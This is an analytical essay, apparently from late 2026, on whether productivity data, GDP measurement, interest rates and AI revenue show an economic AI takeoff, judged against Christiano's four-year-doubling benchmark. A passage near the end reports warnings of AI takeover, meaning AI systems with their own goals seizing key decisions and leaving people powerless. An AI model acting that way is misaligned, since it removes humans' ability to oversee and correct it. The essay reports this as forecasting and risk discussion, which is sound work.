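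The 1% is the total gain since people began using generative AI, but growth depends on how fast the savings increase. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a series from the same survey, shows them rising from 1.4% of hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or about half a percentage point a year. AI would add half a point to annual productivity growth if all the saved time became output, and a quarter of a point if half of it did. This could explain a good part of the 0.7-point rise in growth since the 2010s, though not why the rise began. The August figure of 2.1% suggests that the savings may have stopped rising, at least briefly.

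The inputs are uncertain. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* put the share of hours that workers spend using AI at 6.3% in the second quarter, one percentage point higher than the tracker's figure for August. The survey also asks users how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI, a question that METR's programmers would have answered confidently but incorrectly. Census Bureau figures also rely on workers' own estimates. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* (August 2026) reports that about 55% of workers use AI on the job and that a third of those say it saves them one to two hours.

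The effect on productivity may depend most on how people use the time they save. Output per hour rises if they produce more or do the same work in fewer paid hours, but not if they take longer breaks or wait for a colleague to approve their work. Imas gives the example of a programmer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for reviews. If workers use the time to improve quality, customers benefit, but the improvement may not show up in measured output.

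Danish evidence suggests that workers can save time with AI without working less or earning more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. Output may have risen without changing either.

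The calculation may also be too low. AI users tend to earn more than average, so an hour they save is worth more. The calculation also leaves out new products and work that people would never have attempted without AI. Even without correcting for these omissions, the reported savings already exceed Acemoglu's estimate for the whole decade if most of the saved time becomes output.

### What executives report

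For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. According to the NBER's summary of the study, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years. The average reported gain across all firms was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year.

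The executives expected much larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4%. Those in the United States expected 2.3%, or almost 0.8% a year. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so they may have overlooked gains among their staff. The survey also took place before most of the improvements in AI during 2026.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, got higher figures from almost 750 US financial executives over the same winter. They measured productivity in two ways. First they asked how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, and the average answer was 1.8%. They also asked how AI had changed revenue and employment, and subtracted one from the other:

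implied productivity gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

A firm's implied productivity gain is the percentage AI added to its revenue minus the percentage AI added to its workforce. This gain averaged 0.6% in 2025, a third of the gain the executives reported when asked directly. It was about 0.8% in finance and 0.4% in manufacturing and construction. At least three-quarters of firms had no implied gain, so the average reflects gains at a minority of firms.

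For 2026, the executives expected a direct gain of 3.0% and an implied gain of 1.8%. Baslandze and colleagues think revenue takes time to catch up with improvements inside the firm. They note that the implied gain for 2026 is about the same as the direct estimate for 2025, which would fit a one-year delay. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, so the match shows only that their answers are consistent.

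Even the implied gain may overstate the effect on the economy. Baslandze and colleagues found the largest gains at firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers. If a shop uses AI to win customers from a rival, its revenue per worker rises, but the rival's falls. Higher prices would also raise revenue per worker, even if output stayed the same.

The two surveys asked similar questions but produced very different averages, 0.29% over three years in one and 1.8% in a single year in the other. Differences in countries and wording may explain some of the gap. The lower figures are more credible, because Baslandze and colleagues got 0.6% from the same people when they asked about revenue and jobs. A European study that Imas cites produced a higher estimate. It compared more than 12,000 firms surveyed between 2019 and 2024 and estimated that adopting AI raised a firm's labour productivity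 by 4% on average.

Executives sound much more enthusiastic when they talk to investors. The St. Louis Fed economists collected about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results, held by 5,198 US firms between 2000 and 2025. They searched for sentences about productivity and used a language model to sort them by subject, direction and tense. By the end of 2025, about 15% of these sentences also mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT.

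About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity referred to future gains, compared with roughly three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. The share was similar in 2023 and 2025, so after two more years of experience, executives were no more likely to report gains already achieved. Executives have as much reason to tell investors about past gains as to promise future ones, so the shortage of reported gains is more informative than the optimism.

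### Young workers and total employment

Firms can also raise productivity by producing the same output with fewer people, and there are signs of this among young workers. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues studied US payroll records through September 2025. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15–16% relative to other workers, while experienced workers' employment was fairly stable. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied 285,000 firms and found that those adopting generative AI cut junior employment mainly by hiring fewer people.

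The cause is disputed here too. Another study that Imas summarises found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson's team later reported that the effect they measured becomes statistically significant only from 2024, which is a more plausible date for AI to have started affecting jobs. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2% of firms using AI report reducing employment because of it, while 66% use it to help people with their tasks.

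In a survey by Baslandze and colleagues, weighted to match the US economy, executives expected AI to reduce total employment by only a little, less than 0.4% in 2026. Large companies expected to cut staff, while smaller ones expected to add some. Over three years, the executives expected routine clerical work to shrink by more than two percentage points as a share of jobs, partly offset by more engineers, data analysts and other technical staff. Even if output stayed the same, a 0.4% fall in employment would raise output per worker by only about 0.4%.

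## Whether economic statistics would show a takeoff beginning

Measured growth and productivity look ordinary in late 2026, but this counts against a takeoff only if official figures would show one beginning. Kokotajlo objected to using output as a test because he thought people might lose control of AI before growth changed. AI could also transform production while measured growth stayed smooth, because of how statisticians add different goods together.

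### How a good that becomes nearly free drops out of GDP

Real growth is an average of the growth in every good and service, weighted by how much people spend on each:

real growth = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If food takes up 20% of spending and food production rises by 1%, food adds 0.2 percentage points to growth. When a good gets much cheaper, its share of spending usually falls, so further increases in its production add less to growth.

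John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) with an economy that produces three units each of apples and brass, at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents a unit and people buy 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the old prices, but rises only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the new ones.

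American statisticians take a type of average of the two answers, which here gives growth of 102%. They repeat the calculation with new prices in each period and link the results, a method called chaining. The table shows what happens if brass production grows fivefold and its price falls by 90% every year.

| Year | Units of brass | Brass's share of spending | Real growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
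| 0 | 3 | 50% | |
| 1 | 15 | 33% | 102% |
| 2 | 75 | 20% | 67% |
| 3 | 375 | 11% | 41% |
| 4 | 1,875 | 6% | 23% |
| 5 | 9,375 | 3% | 13% |

The brass industry never slows down, but its contribution to growth falls almost to zero. If brass had started at 2% of spending, roughly software's share of American GDP, the same boom would add less than 10% to measured output in total, however long it lasted.

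Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has changed least. American real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960, yet he guesses that a laptop, a smartphone or an internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income that year, if it could have been made at all. He used to think steady GDP growth was fairly strong evidence that AI would also progress steadily. He now thinks it is almost no evidence, because GDP would look smooth even after a massive jump in AI. Measured at prices from after the jump, GDP would mostly reflect goods that AI had not made cheap, such as old master paintings.

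Wentworth seems right that smooth growth can conceal uneven technology. His claim about a massive jump is weaker, because it works best if statisticians value past output at later prices. Most rich countries now use chaining, which values each year's growth at roughly that year's prices, as a reply to *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* points out. In the table, output doubles in the first year, while brass is still a large part of spending, and later price cuts do not reduce the growth recorded for that year. Wentworth accepts that rapid growth in one industry shows up for a few years under chaining. GDP could therefore fail to show a revolution in a small industry, but it would probably show the start of one that affected half the economy.

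Another reply is that the low weight is justified. In 1960 people used scarce transistors for important work such as planning space flights, while an extra transistor today might slightly sharpen a video. If people still badly wanted more of a good after it became cheap, they would keep spending on it and it would keep its weight. Wentworth answers that the benefit to consumers is the wrong thing to measure for predicting how fast AI will progress.

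A commenter called maximkazhenkov describes a harder case, a pill that gives everyone 30 more years of health. If the pill is expensive at first and gradually gets cheaper, its sales raise GDP a lot. If it goes on sale at a trivial price, it adds little to GDP and destroys much of the existing healthcare industry, so measured growth might turn negative. The commenter concludes that GDP growth "has slow takeoff built in as an assumption". This is a weakness of Christiano's benchmark, and it matters most for sudden breakthroughs, which the benchmark should identify as fast.

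### Free services and new goods

Free services cause a similar problem. Someone who gets tax advice from a free chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 may be better off, but GDP falls by $300 until somebody spends the money on something else. Economists can estimate what such services are worth by asking people how much they would accept to give them up. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues do this in a project called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits).

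A rough calculation shows how much value GDP might miss by leaving out free AI services. The United States has about 270 million adults. If each would have to be paid $500 a year to give up these services, they are worth $135 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP. That is about as large as AI's measured contribution to growth, so the omission matters for judging AI's effects today. But to hide a doubling of American output, free services would have to be worth about $120,000 a year per adult.

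The economist Philip Trammell thinks surveys could in principle correct for free services, but he sees a deeper flaw in GDP. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he argues that new goods can lower measured growth while making everyone better off. In his example, an economy produces only food, and production grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As people get enough to eat, they spend a larger share of their money on music, so measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They have music as well as all the food they would have had without the quartet, but real GDP is lower than it would have been.

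Anyone can already copy *The Canterbury Tales* without limit for free, so readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. Trammell describes an economy in which this happens to every good. Each good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved all their spending on it to newer goods, and GDP grows at a constant rate throughout.

Machines in this model can do everything, unlike those in Jones and Tonetti's model, but growth stays moderate because the machines keep inventing things that are slow to produce at first.

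### What a boom in physical production would do

Trammell doesn't conclude that GDP growth would stay low under full automation. As in the models of explosive growth, robots that could make everything, including more robots, would keep multiplying even without new inventions. Better robots would multiply faster, perhaps far faster, since some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

Trammell calls this a powerful argument but says it depends on what people choose to buy. He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, permanently limits growth before it exceeds ten times today's rate, or roughly 30% a year. If nothing does, he gives a 25% chance that growth peaks below that level anyway. Together these make a 50% chance that growth never exceeds that level.

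His uncertainty therefore weakens Christiano's benchmark less than his examples suggest. His median forecast is fast enough for a four-year doubling if the growth lasts, but in the lower half of his range, growth could be much slower, even below today's rate.

A large expansion of factories, power stations and housing would be especially easy to see in economic statistics. Suppose physical goods, construction and energy make up 40% of spending, and AI raises their production by 50% a year while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 21% in the first year. Even if the physical sector's share of spending falls by five percentage points every year as its products get cheaper, total output rises by about 90% in four years, just short of a doubling, while physical production grows fivefold. GDP would understate the change, but its growth would still be clearly faster than normal.

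Flaws in GDP could hide much of AI's value to consumers, or a dramatic change in a few cheap digital services. But they are a poor explanation for why measured growth is still about 3%, because nobody has reported a boom in the physical economy anywhere near the scale of a takeoff.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In a reply to the LessWrong post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a commenter asked what statistic would have shown computers replacing typists. Total output would not have shown this, so it makes sense to watch other measures too. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an "economic singularity", in which improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy and make growth rise rapidly. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

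The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adapted three of his tests for its Takeoff Tracker, and the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* explains why it left out the others.

| Nordhaus's test | What it means | Used in the Takeoff Tracker? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace labour | As machines get cheaper, businesses buy so many that spending on them rises relative to wages | No, because it is hard to estimate regularly |
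| Productivity growth rises | Output per hour, or total factor productivity, speeds up | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | More income goes to owners of machines, buildings and software, and less to workers | Yes |
| Capital rises relative to output | The economy accumulates machines faster than output grows | No, because better machines could push the ratio down |
| Computing's share of capital rises | Computers and software become a larger part of what businesses own | Yes |
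| Unmeasured productivity growth rises | More of the gains fall outside GDP | Not yet, but the lab plans to use GDP-B |

The test about replacing labour is the closest to Jones and Tonetti's argument. It requires an elasticity of substitution above one, but they prefer a value of 0.3. If they are right, the economy clearly fails the test today, although AI that could do nearly every job would presumably raise the elasticity.

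### How the Takeoff Tracker works

The tracker has twelve indicators for the United States. It supplements Nordhaus's tests with energy, interest rates, overall growth and a measure of how much human work remains in supply chains. This last measure is capital's share of a product's price. If $600 of the price of a $1,000 laptop ends up as wages along its supply chain and $400 goes to owners of capital, capital's share is 40%. A share of 100% would mean that machines were making more machines without any paid human work, as in Trammell's robot economy.

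For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the way an unusually good or bad period tends to carry over into the next. It then simulates many possible histories from the fitted trend, fits a new trend to each, and uses the new trends to simulate the years since 2019. This gives a range of values that ordinary fluctuations could have produced.

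The lab compares a one-year average of the actual data with a one-year average of the simulations. An actual value at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as evidence against takeoff, and a value between the 20th and 80th percentiles is neutral. Values from the 80th percentile up to the 95th are mild evidence for takeoff, and values at or above the 95th are strong evidence.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched its AI indicators in June, when the tracker's readings were:

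| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence (3) | Computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral (7) | Output growth; total factor productivity growth; labour productivity growth; ten-year real interest rate; capital's share in the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; total energy use |
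| Evidence against (0) | None |

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of takeoff". If nothing had changed, chance would still produce an average of 0.6 strong readings and 1.8 mild ones. The actual counts are a little higher, but three of the five positive readings concern software and computing equipment and partly overlap.

Both strong readings also continue trends that began well before generative AI. The simulations assume that each indicator stayed at its 2010 trend level, so an indicator that kept rising at its old pace can eventually count as strong evidence of takeoff. The lab chose this because it considers a persistent trend to be evidence too. That choice is reasonable for testing whether the economy has been moving slowly towards automation for decades, but it makes these two readings nearly useless for telling whether AI has recently changed anything.

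The supply-chain measures seem more informative because they would have to rise substantially before robots could multiply without human labour. Capital's share in electronics was flat or falling slightly. Electricity generation was growing slightly faster than usual, which data centres could explain.

The tracker is better at confirming a takeoff than at giving early warning. The lab chose measures of effects that have already occurred, and averaging over a year makes the readings slower to change. The one indicator that depends mainly on expectations, the real interest rate, has risen considerably since June.

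### Why expected growth or catastrophe should raise interest rates

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. If a bond pays 5% and prices rise by 2%, the lender's real return is about 3%. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause explosive growth or kill everyone.

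People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save for later either. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, combines these effects:

r = ρ + θ × g + m

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, θ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and extinction risk is zero, the real rate is 3%. If people are instead certain that growth will be 30%, the level at which Chow and colleagues call AI transformative, the real rate is 31%.

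Investors are not certain, so the effect on actual bonds would be much smaller. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 30% in five years and stay there, and a 90% chance that it won't jump. With θ at 1, that raises the ten-year real rate by about 0.75 percentage points. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years raises it by about one point, so bond yields cannot show whether investors expect faster growth or fear extinction.

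Chow and colleagues find that higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. They reach similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The simple comparison only modestly supports applying the rule to transformative AI, because it uses overlapping periods and past growth never came near 30%. They also warn that high rates can cause low growth over a few years, and that share prices are harder to interpret. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today.

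Other economists have suggested reasons why interest rates might respond more or less strongly. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that rates rise substantially before transformative AI arrives if richer households will control more of the AI labour that replaces workers. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI mainly brings desirable new goods, as in Trammell's examples, an extra dollar could be as valuable in the future as it is now, and people would have less reason to borrow.

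### Real yields in late 2026

*10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, 2026) lists the ten-year real yield on American government bonds as 2.90% on 4 December 2026. It was 1.85% a year earlier and 1.6% when Chow and colleagues first published their argument in January 2023. On most days since 2003 it has been below 1.1%, and before 2026 it had exceeded 2.90% only during the panic of late 2008.

| | December 2025 | December 2026 | Change |
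|---|---|---|---|
| Real yield | 1.85% | 2.90% | +1.05 points |
| Expected inflation | 2.26% | 2.11% | −0.15 points |
| Ordinary ten-year yield | 4.11% | 5.01% | +0.90 points |

About half of the rise has come since mid-July, when YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026) put the real yield at 2.36%. The tracker's interest-rate indicator might therefore be higher now than it was in June, although the one-year average will have reduced the effect.

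The formula gives an increase of about this size for a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, or for a 14% chance of the jump to 30% growth. Several other changes could have raised yields by the same amount, so the increase doesn't mean that investors believe either probability.

*Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and similar companies issued almost $220 billion of bonds between January and mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. When companies want to borrow more, investors can demand higher returns, so the AI building boom could raise bond yields even if no one expected explosive growth.

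The American budget deficit is about $1.9 trillion this year, far more than technology companies are borrowing. The economist Robin Brooks therefore thinks investors want a higher return for the risk of lending to a heavily indebted government. *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026) argues that data on national saving and investment overwhelmingly support this explanation. However, large deficits are not new, while borrowing by AI companies has more than doubled.

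AI shares fell in early November because investors feared tighter planning rules for data centres, and Brooks treats this as a natural experiment. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports that two-year and ten-year yields fell that week, but the implied rate on a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not. Brooks takes this as evidence that deficits are responsible for the rise in long-term yields. His test is more convincing against the borrowing explanation than against Chow and colleagues' argument, because tighter planning rules might cut data-centre construction next year without changing what investors expect AI to do in the 2040s.

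The Federal Reserve raised its short-term interest rate in September, and in early December markets expected it to do so again. By one official model, expectations of higher short-term rates explain about 0.54 percentage points of the year's rise in the ten-year yield, and extra compensation for lending for a long time explains the other 0.36. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) describes three models in which expected short-term rates are also the main factor. The central bank might keep rates high partly because AI investment is stimulating the economy, so this explanation overlaps with one based on AI.

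Analysts at the Dutch bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They think expectations of faster growth account for most of that effect, and AI companies' debt for much less. A fifth of this year's 0.90-point rise is about 0.2 points. The formula would give the same increase for a 2–3% chance of the jump to 30% growth. A more ordinary explanation is that investors, like many economists, expect AI to raise growth by a few tenths of a point.

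The gap between short-term and long-term yields also gives little sign that investors expect explosive growth. If they thought growth would soar in the early 2030s, they should demand much higher interest on a ten-year loan than on a two-year one. The ten-year yield is only 0.22 percentage points above the two-year yield, compared with a typical gap of 0.96 points since 2003.

Investors could be wrong. In the original version of their argument, Chow and colleagues wrote that low long-term rates meant either that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly underestimating it. Someone who expects a takeoff within a few years can still choose the second explanation, but they should then expect real yields to rise much further as other investors come to agree.

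## What modest effects so far imply for each view

Ordinary growth in 2026 is evidence against slow takeoff only for people who also expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. If the transformation comes in the late 2030s, today's figures would look much the same under slow or fast takeoff. AI's output is still a tiny share of the total, and even if it tripled every year, it would hardly change the total until shortly before it dominated.

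### Adding AI output to human output

The LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. AI's part grows much faster but starts so small that it might not affect GDP until AI is close to transformative. In that case, AI could improve gradually for years and the takeoff would still fail Christiano's benchmark.

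Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people:

total output = human output + AI output

Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output, A, multiplies by g every year. Total output doubles over the next year when 1 + gA = 2(1 + A), so the doubling begins when A = 1/(g − 2). If AI output triples each year, the doubling begins when AI produces as much as people do. Total output is then 2, and a year later it is 1 + 3, or 4. The table shows the four years before the doubling begins, calculated backwards from that point.

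| | AI output multiplies by 2.5 | by 3 | by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output when the one-year doubling begins | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AI output four years earlier | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Growth in total output, first year | 7% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Second year | 17% | 7% | 2% |
| Third year | 36% | 20% | 9% |
| Fourth year | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Total output over the four years | × 2.85 | × 1.98 | × 1.50 |
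| Takeoff | Slow | Borderline | Fast |

The dividing line is just under 3, but it rises to about 3.2 if human output also grows by 3% a year. This is why Christiano counts the tripling case as slow.

The model also shows that today's figures are weak evidence about takeoff speed, because different growth paths can look alike now. Suppose AI use now adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The one-year doubling would then be about seven and a half years away if AI output multiplies by 2.5 a year, six years away if it triples, and four and a half if it quadruples. The benchmark depends on how fast AI output grows once it is about as large as the output of the rest of the economy, and nobody has observed that yet.

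When Christiano wrote this, he thought AI output was already more than tripling each year, which would make takeoff fast if it continued. He expected growth to slow because factories and computers can't be built as quickly as software can be copied, and because AI research needs computers for experiments, so doubling the researchers doesn't double the results. Some of the recent growth also came from rapidly rising investment, which is harder to sustain once companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

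He listed reasons for a faster takeoff too. Although few people work on AI research, most AI systems might. If half of AI's work went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably when AI was doing the work of millions of people, long before it matched the billions in the labour force. An extra AI system also adds little value today but should add more as the systems improve. He concluded that takeoff might well be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how heavily AI research counts in each measure.

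### When AI and people are more productive together

People and AI are not perfect substitutes today. A programmer with an AI assistant can produce more than the two would separately. Economists call such inputs complements, and Christiano expected complementarity to slow takeoff significantly. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of it, in which AI handles short tasks well but still needs people for long ones, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

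A formula with an elasticity of substitution of 2 illustrates the effect:

total output = (√human output + √AI output)²

In this version of the model, people and AI that would each produce 1 unit alone produce 4 together. If the amount AI could produce alone quadruples every year, which gave a fast takeoff in the simple model, takeoff is now slow, because total output more than doubles (it grows 2.7-fold) in the four years before the first one-year doubling. Takeoff is fast only if AI's output alone grows more than about 5.6-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold in the simple model.

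This supports the slow-takeoff view less than it appears to, because revenue doesn't measure what AI could produce alone. While AI is small, most of its contribution in this formula comes from helping people, and that contribution doubles only when AI's standalone output quadruples. If the contribution grew fivefold a year, standalone output would be growing about 25-fold, far above the line. Complementarity leads to a slow takeoff only if growth has slowed a lot by the time AI makes up a large part of the economy.

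With stronger complementarity, there might be no one-year doubling. If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, the work that only people can do eventually limits total output. A reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast* holds that complementarity is low enough to ignore in practice, but its author accepted that slow takeoff would be likely if that was wrong.

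### Extrapolating AI revenue

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in 2025 when AI would become a large part of the US economy. AI companies' revenue had roughly tripled every year for two and a half years and was heading for about $20 billion. He assumed that half of it came from the United States and that every dollar of revenue corresponded to $10 of output, since customers usually gain more from a product than they pay. On these assumptions, AI would account for 20% of US GDP when its American revenue reached about $600 billion, which would happen in the first half of 2029 if the tripling continued. Most of the increase would come in the final year, when GDP would grow by roughly 10%.

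AI revenue has since grown faster than Greenblatt projected. Tripling would have brought it to $60 billion in 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone should take in more than $75 billion. Their combined revenue is now running at roughly $125 billion a year, which under Greenblatt's assumptions already implies that AI accounts for about 2% of US output.

That looks too high. If half the time American workers say AI saves them became extra production, output would rise by about 1%, or $320 billion. That is about $5 for each dollar of American AI revenue. Greenblatt himself thought the ratio might be 3 or 5. The table shows when AI would reach 20% of US output, starting from the current rate.

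| Revenue growth each year | $10 of output per $1 of revenue | $5 per $1 | $3 per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | Spring 2030 | Spring 2031 | Early 2032 |
| Triples | Early 2029 | Autumn 2029 | Early 2030 |
| Grows fivefold | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2028 | Early 2029 |

The ratio matters less than the growth rate. If revenue triples every year, cutting the ratio from 10 to 5 delays the date by only seven or eight months.

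The same method gives dates for the whole world. If each dollar of AI revenue corresponds to $5 of output, AI contributes about 0.5% of world output today. In the simple model, faster growth in that contribution makes takeoff both faster and earlier. The one-year doubling would begin in mid-2033 if AI's contribution multiplied by 2.5 each year, in autumn 2031 if it tripled and in spring 2030 if it quadrupled.

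One objection is that companies grow more slowly as they get bigger. A comment on Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, quotes an analysis of fast-growing software companies in which each doubling of revenue cuts the growth rate by a third to a half. OpenAI and Anthropic together are growing by about 450% a year. If that rate fell by a third with each doubling, their revenue would pass $1 trillion in mid-2028 and $4 trillion in spring 2030. If it fell by half, their revenue would pass $1 trillion in autumn 2028 and $4 trillion in early 2033. At $4 trillion, revenue would be growing by 59% a year in the first case and 14% in the second. Total output can't double in a year at either rate, so an ordinary slowdown would lead to a slow takeoff or to none.

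Greenblatt expected AI revenue growth to slow too, but not because AI companies would run out of new customers for a successful product, as most companies do. AI companies keep replacing their product with a much better one. He gave about a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least exponentially until AI accounted for 20% of US GDP, and that it would reach that level before 2030. He also thought chip factories might reach their limits around 2029.

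This year's evidence so far fits a slowdown. In May, the same commenter pointed out that Anthropic had tripled its revenue in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it by about 80 in a year, and expected growth to slow within a few months. By the third quarter, the pace had fallen to a little under fivefold a year, and OpenAI's revenue has since been flat for two months. Fivefold growth is still well above the threefold dividing line, but AI's contribution must grow about 200-fold to match human output, which leaves plenty of time for growth to fall below that line.

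### How much time a four-year doubling needs

The benchmark requires world output to double over four full years before the one-year doubling starts, and some of those years may already have passed. Suppose the one-year doubling begins at the end of 2029. The latest four-year period that could qualify runs from the start of 2026 to the end of 2029. World growth in 2026 is about 3%, so output would have to grow by about 25% in each of the next three years. If growth in 2027 matches the IMF's forecast of 3.4%, output would have to grow by 37% a year in 2028 and 2029. If growth in 2028 is similar to 2027, output would have to grow by about 82% in 2029 alone.

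| One-year doubling begins at the end of | Growth needed first for takeoff to be slow |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Just over 80% in 2027 |
| 2028 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| 2029 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| 2030 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |
| 2035 | 19% a year from 2032 to 2035 |

Someone who expects the one-year doubling to begin in 2028 should therefore treat this year's growth as strong evidence for a fast takeoff. For someone who expects it to begin in 2036, this year's growth is almost no evidence either way, because a slow takeoff would not require growth to speed up until the early 2030s.

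Most people are unsure when the one-year doubling will begin, so their probability of slow takeoff depends partly on how likely they think each date is. Suppose a forecaster gives slow takeoff a 10% chance if the doubling begins before 2030 and a 70% chance if it begins later. If she thinks the early date has a 20% chance, her overall probability of slow takeoff is 58%. If she then raises that 20% to 60% because of news about AI research, her overall probability falls to 34%, even though no economic statistic has changed.

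The table gives dates for a change in output, which could come years after the most powerful AI is built if businesses adopt it as slowly as Davidson expected.

### Shorter timelines in late 2026

Many people who study AI risk shortened their timelines in November 2026, after the testing organisation METR reported that AI research at Anthropic was accelerating. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, now has a median date of July 2027 for AI that outperforms top human experts. ronbodkin's version of the project's model gives February 2029. Most of the difference comes from one assumption about how quickly AI learns to judge whether a research result will be useful outside the test that produced it. If AI improves at this as fast as it improves at predicting what will work at a larger scale, the model's date becomes June 2027.

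*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, puts the chance at around 20%. He doubts that AI could make ten years of progress in six months with a fixed supply of computing power. His median date for full automation is 2040, which is late enough for a slow takeoff.

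Christiano has also become much more worried about the near future. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, and in November he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems with goals of their own would make the decisions that matter, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. *Driverless* and *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) both report that he told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them.

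In an interview a few days later, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development down. He thought the risk of takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His main short-term concern was that AI companies are automating their own research.

These dates are hard to reconcile with a slow takeoff. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and quickly transformed the economy, output could complete a four-year doubling first only if it grew by more than 80% next year. Anyone who adopts Christiano's new timelines should therefore give fast takeoff a higher probability than he did when he thought the 2030s were the most likely decade.

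However, his warning is about who controls the future. He did not present it as a forecast of output, and he did not withdraw the benchmark. People could lose control of AI without output doubling in a year, and by his own figures superintelligence within a year is less likely than not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks Christiano's picture is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016, apart from the timing. But the benchmark depends mostly on timing.

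In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks some people are overreacting to the METR report. He puts the chance that AI can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and he would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI still couldn't do so by the end of 2028. He notes that companies or governments might decide to slow development, which would lengthen every timeline and give a slow takeoff more time to happen.

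### Whether takeoff has begun

Some people in online discussions of the old debate argue that the evidence so far can't favour either side. The debate concerned what would happen once AI was much more capable than today's. World output has not doubled in four years or in one, so on this view takeoff has not started and nobody has observed its speed.

Others reply that takeoff has begun, but in an unexpected form. AI became better than most people at some kinds of work, including programming and mathematics, while remaining poor at others. People used to imagine a clear moment when AI would reach human level.

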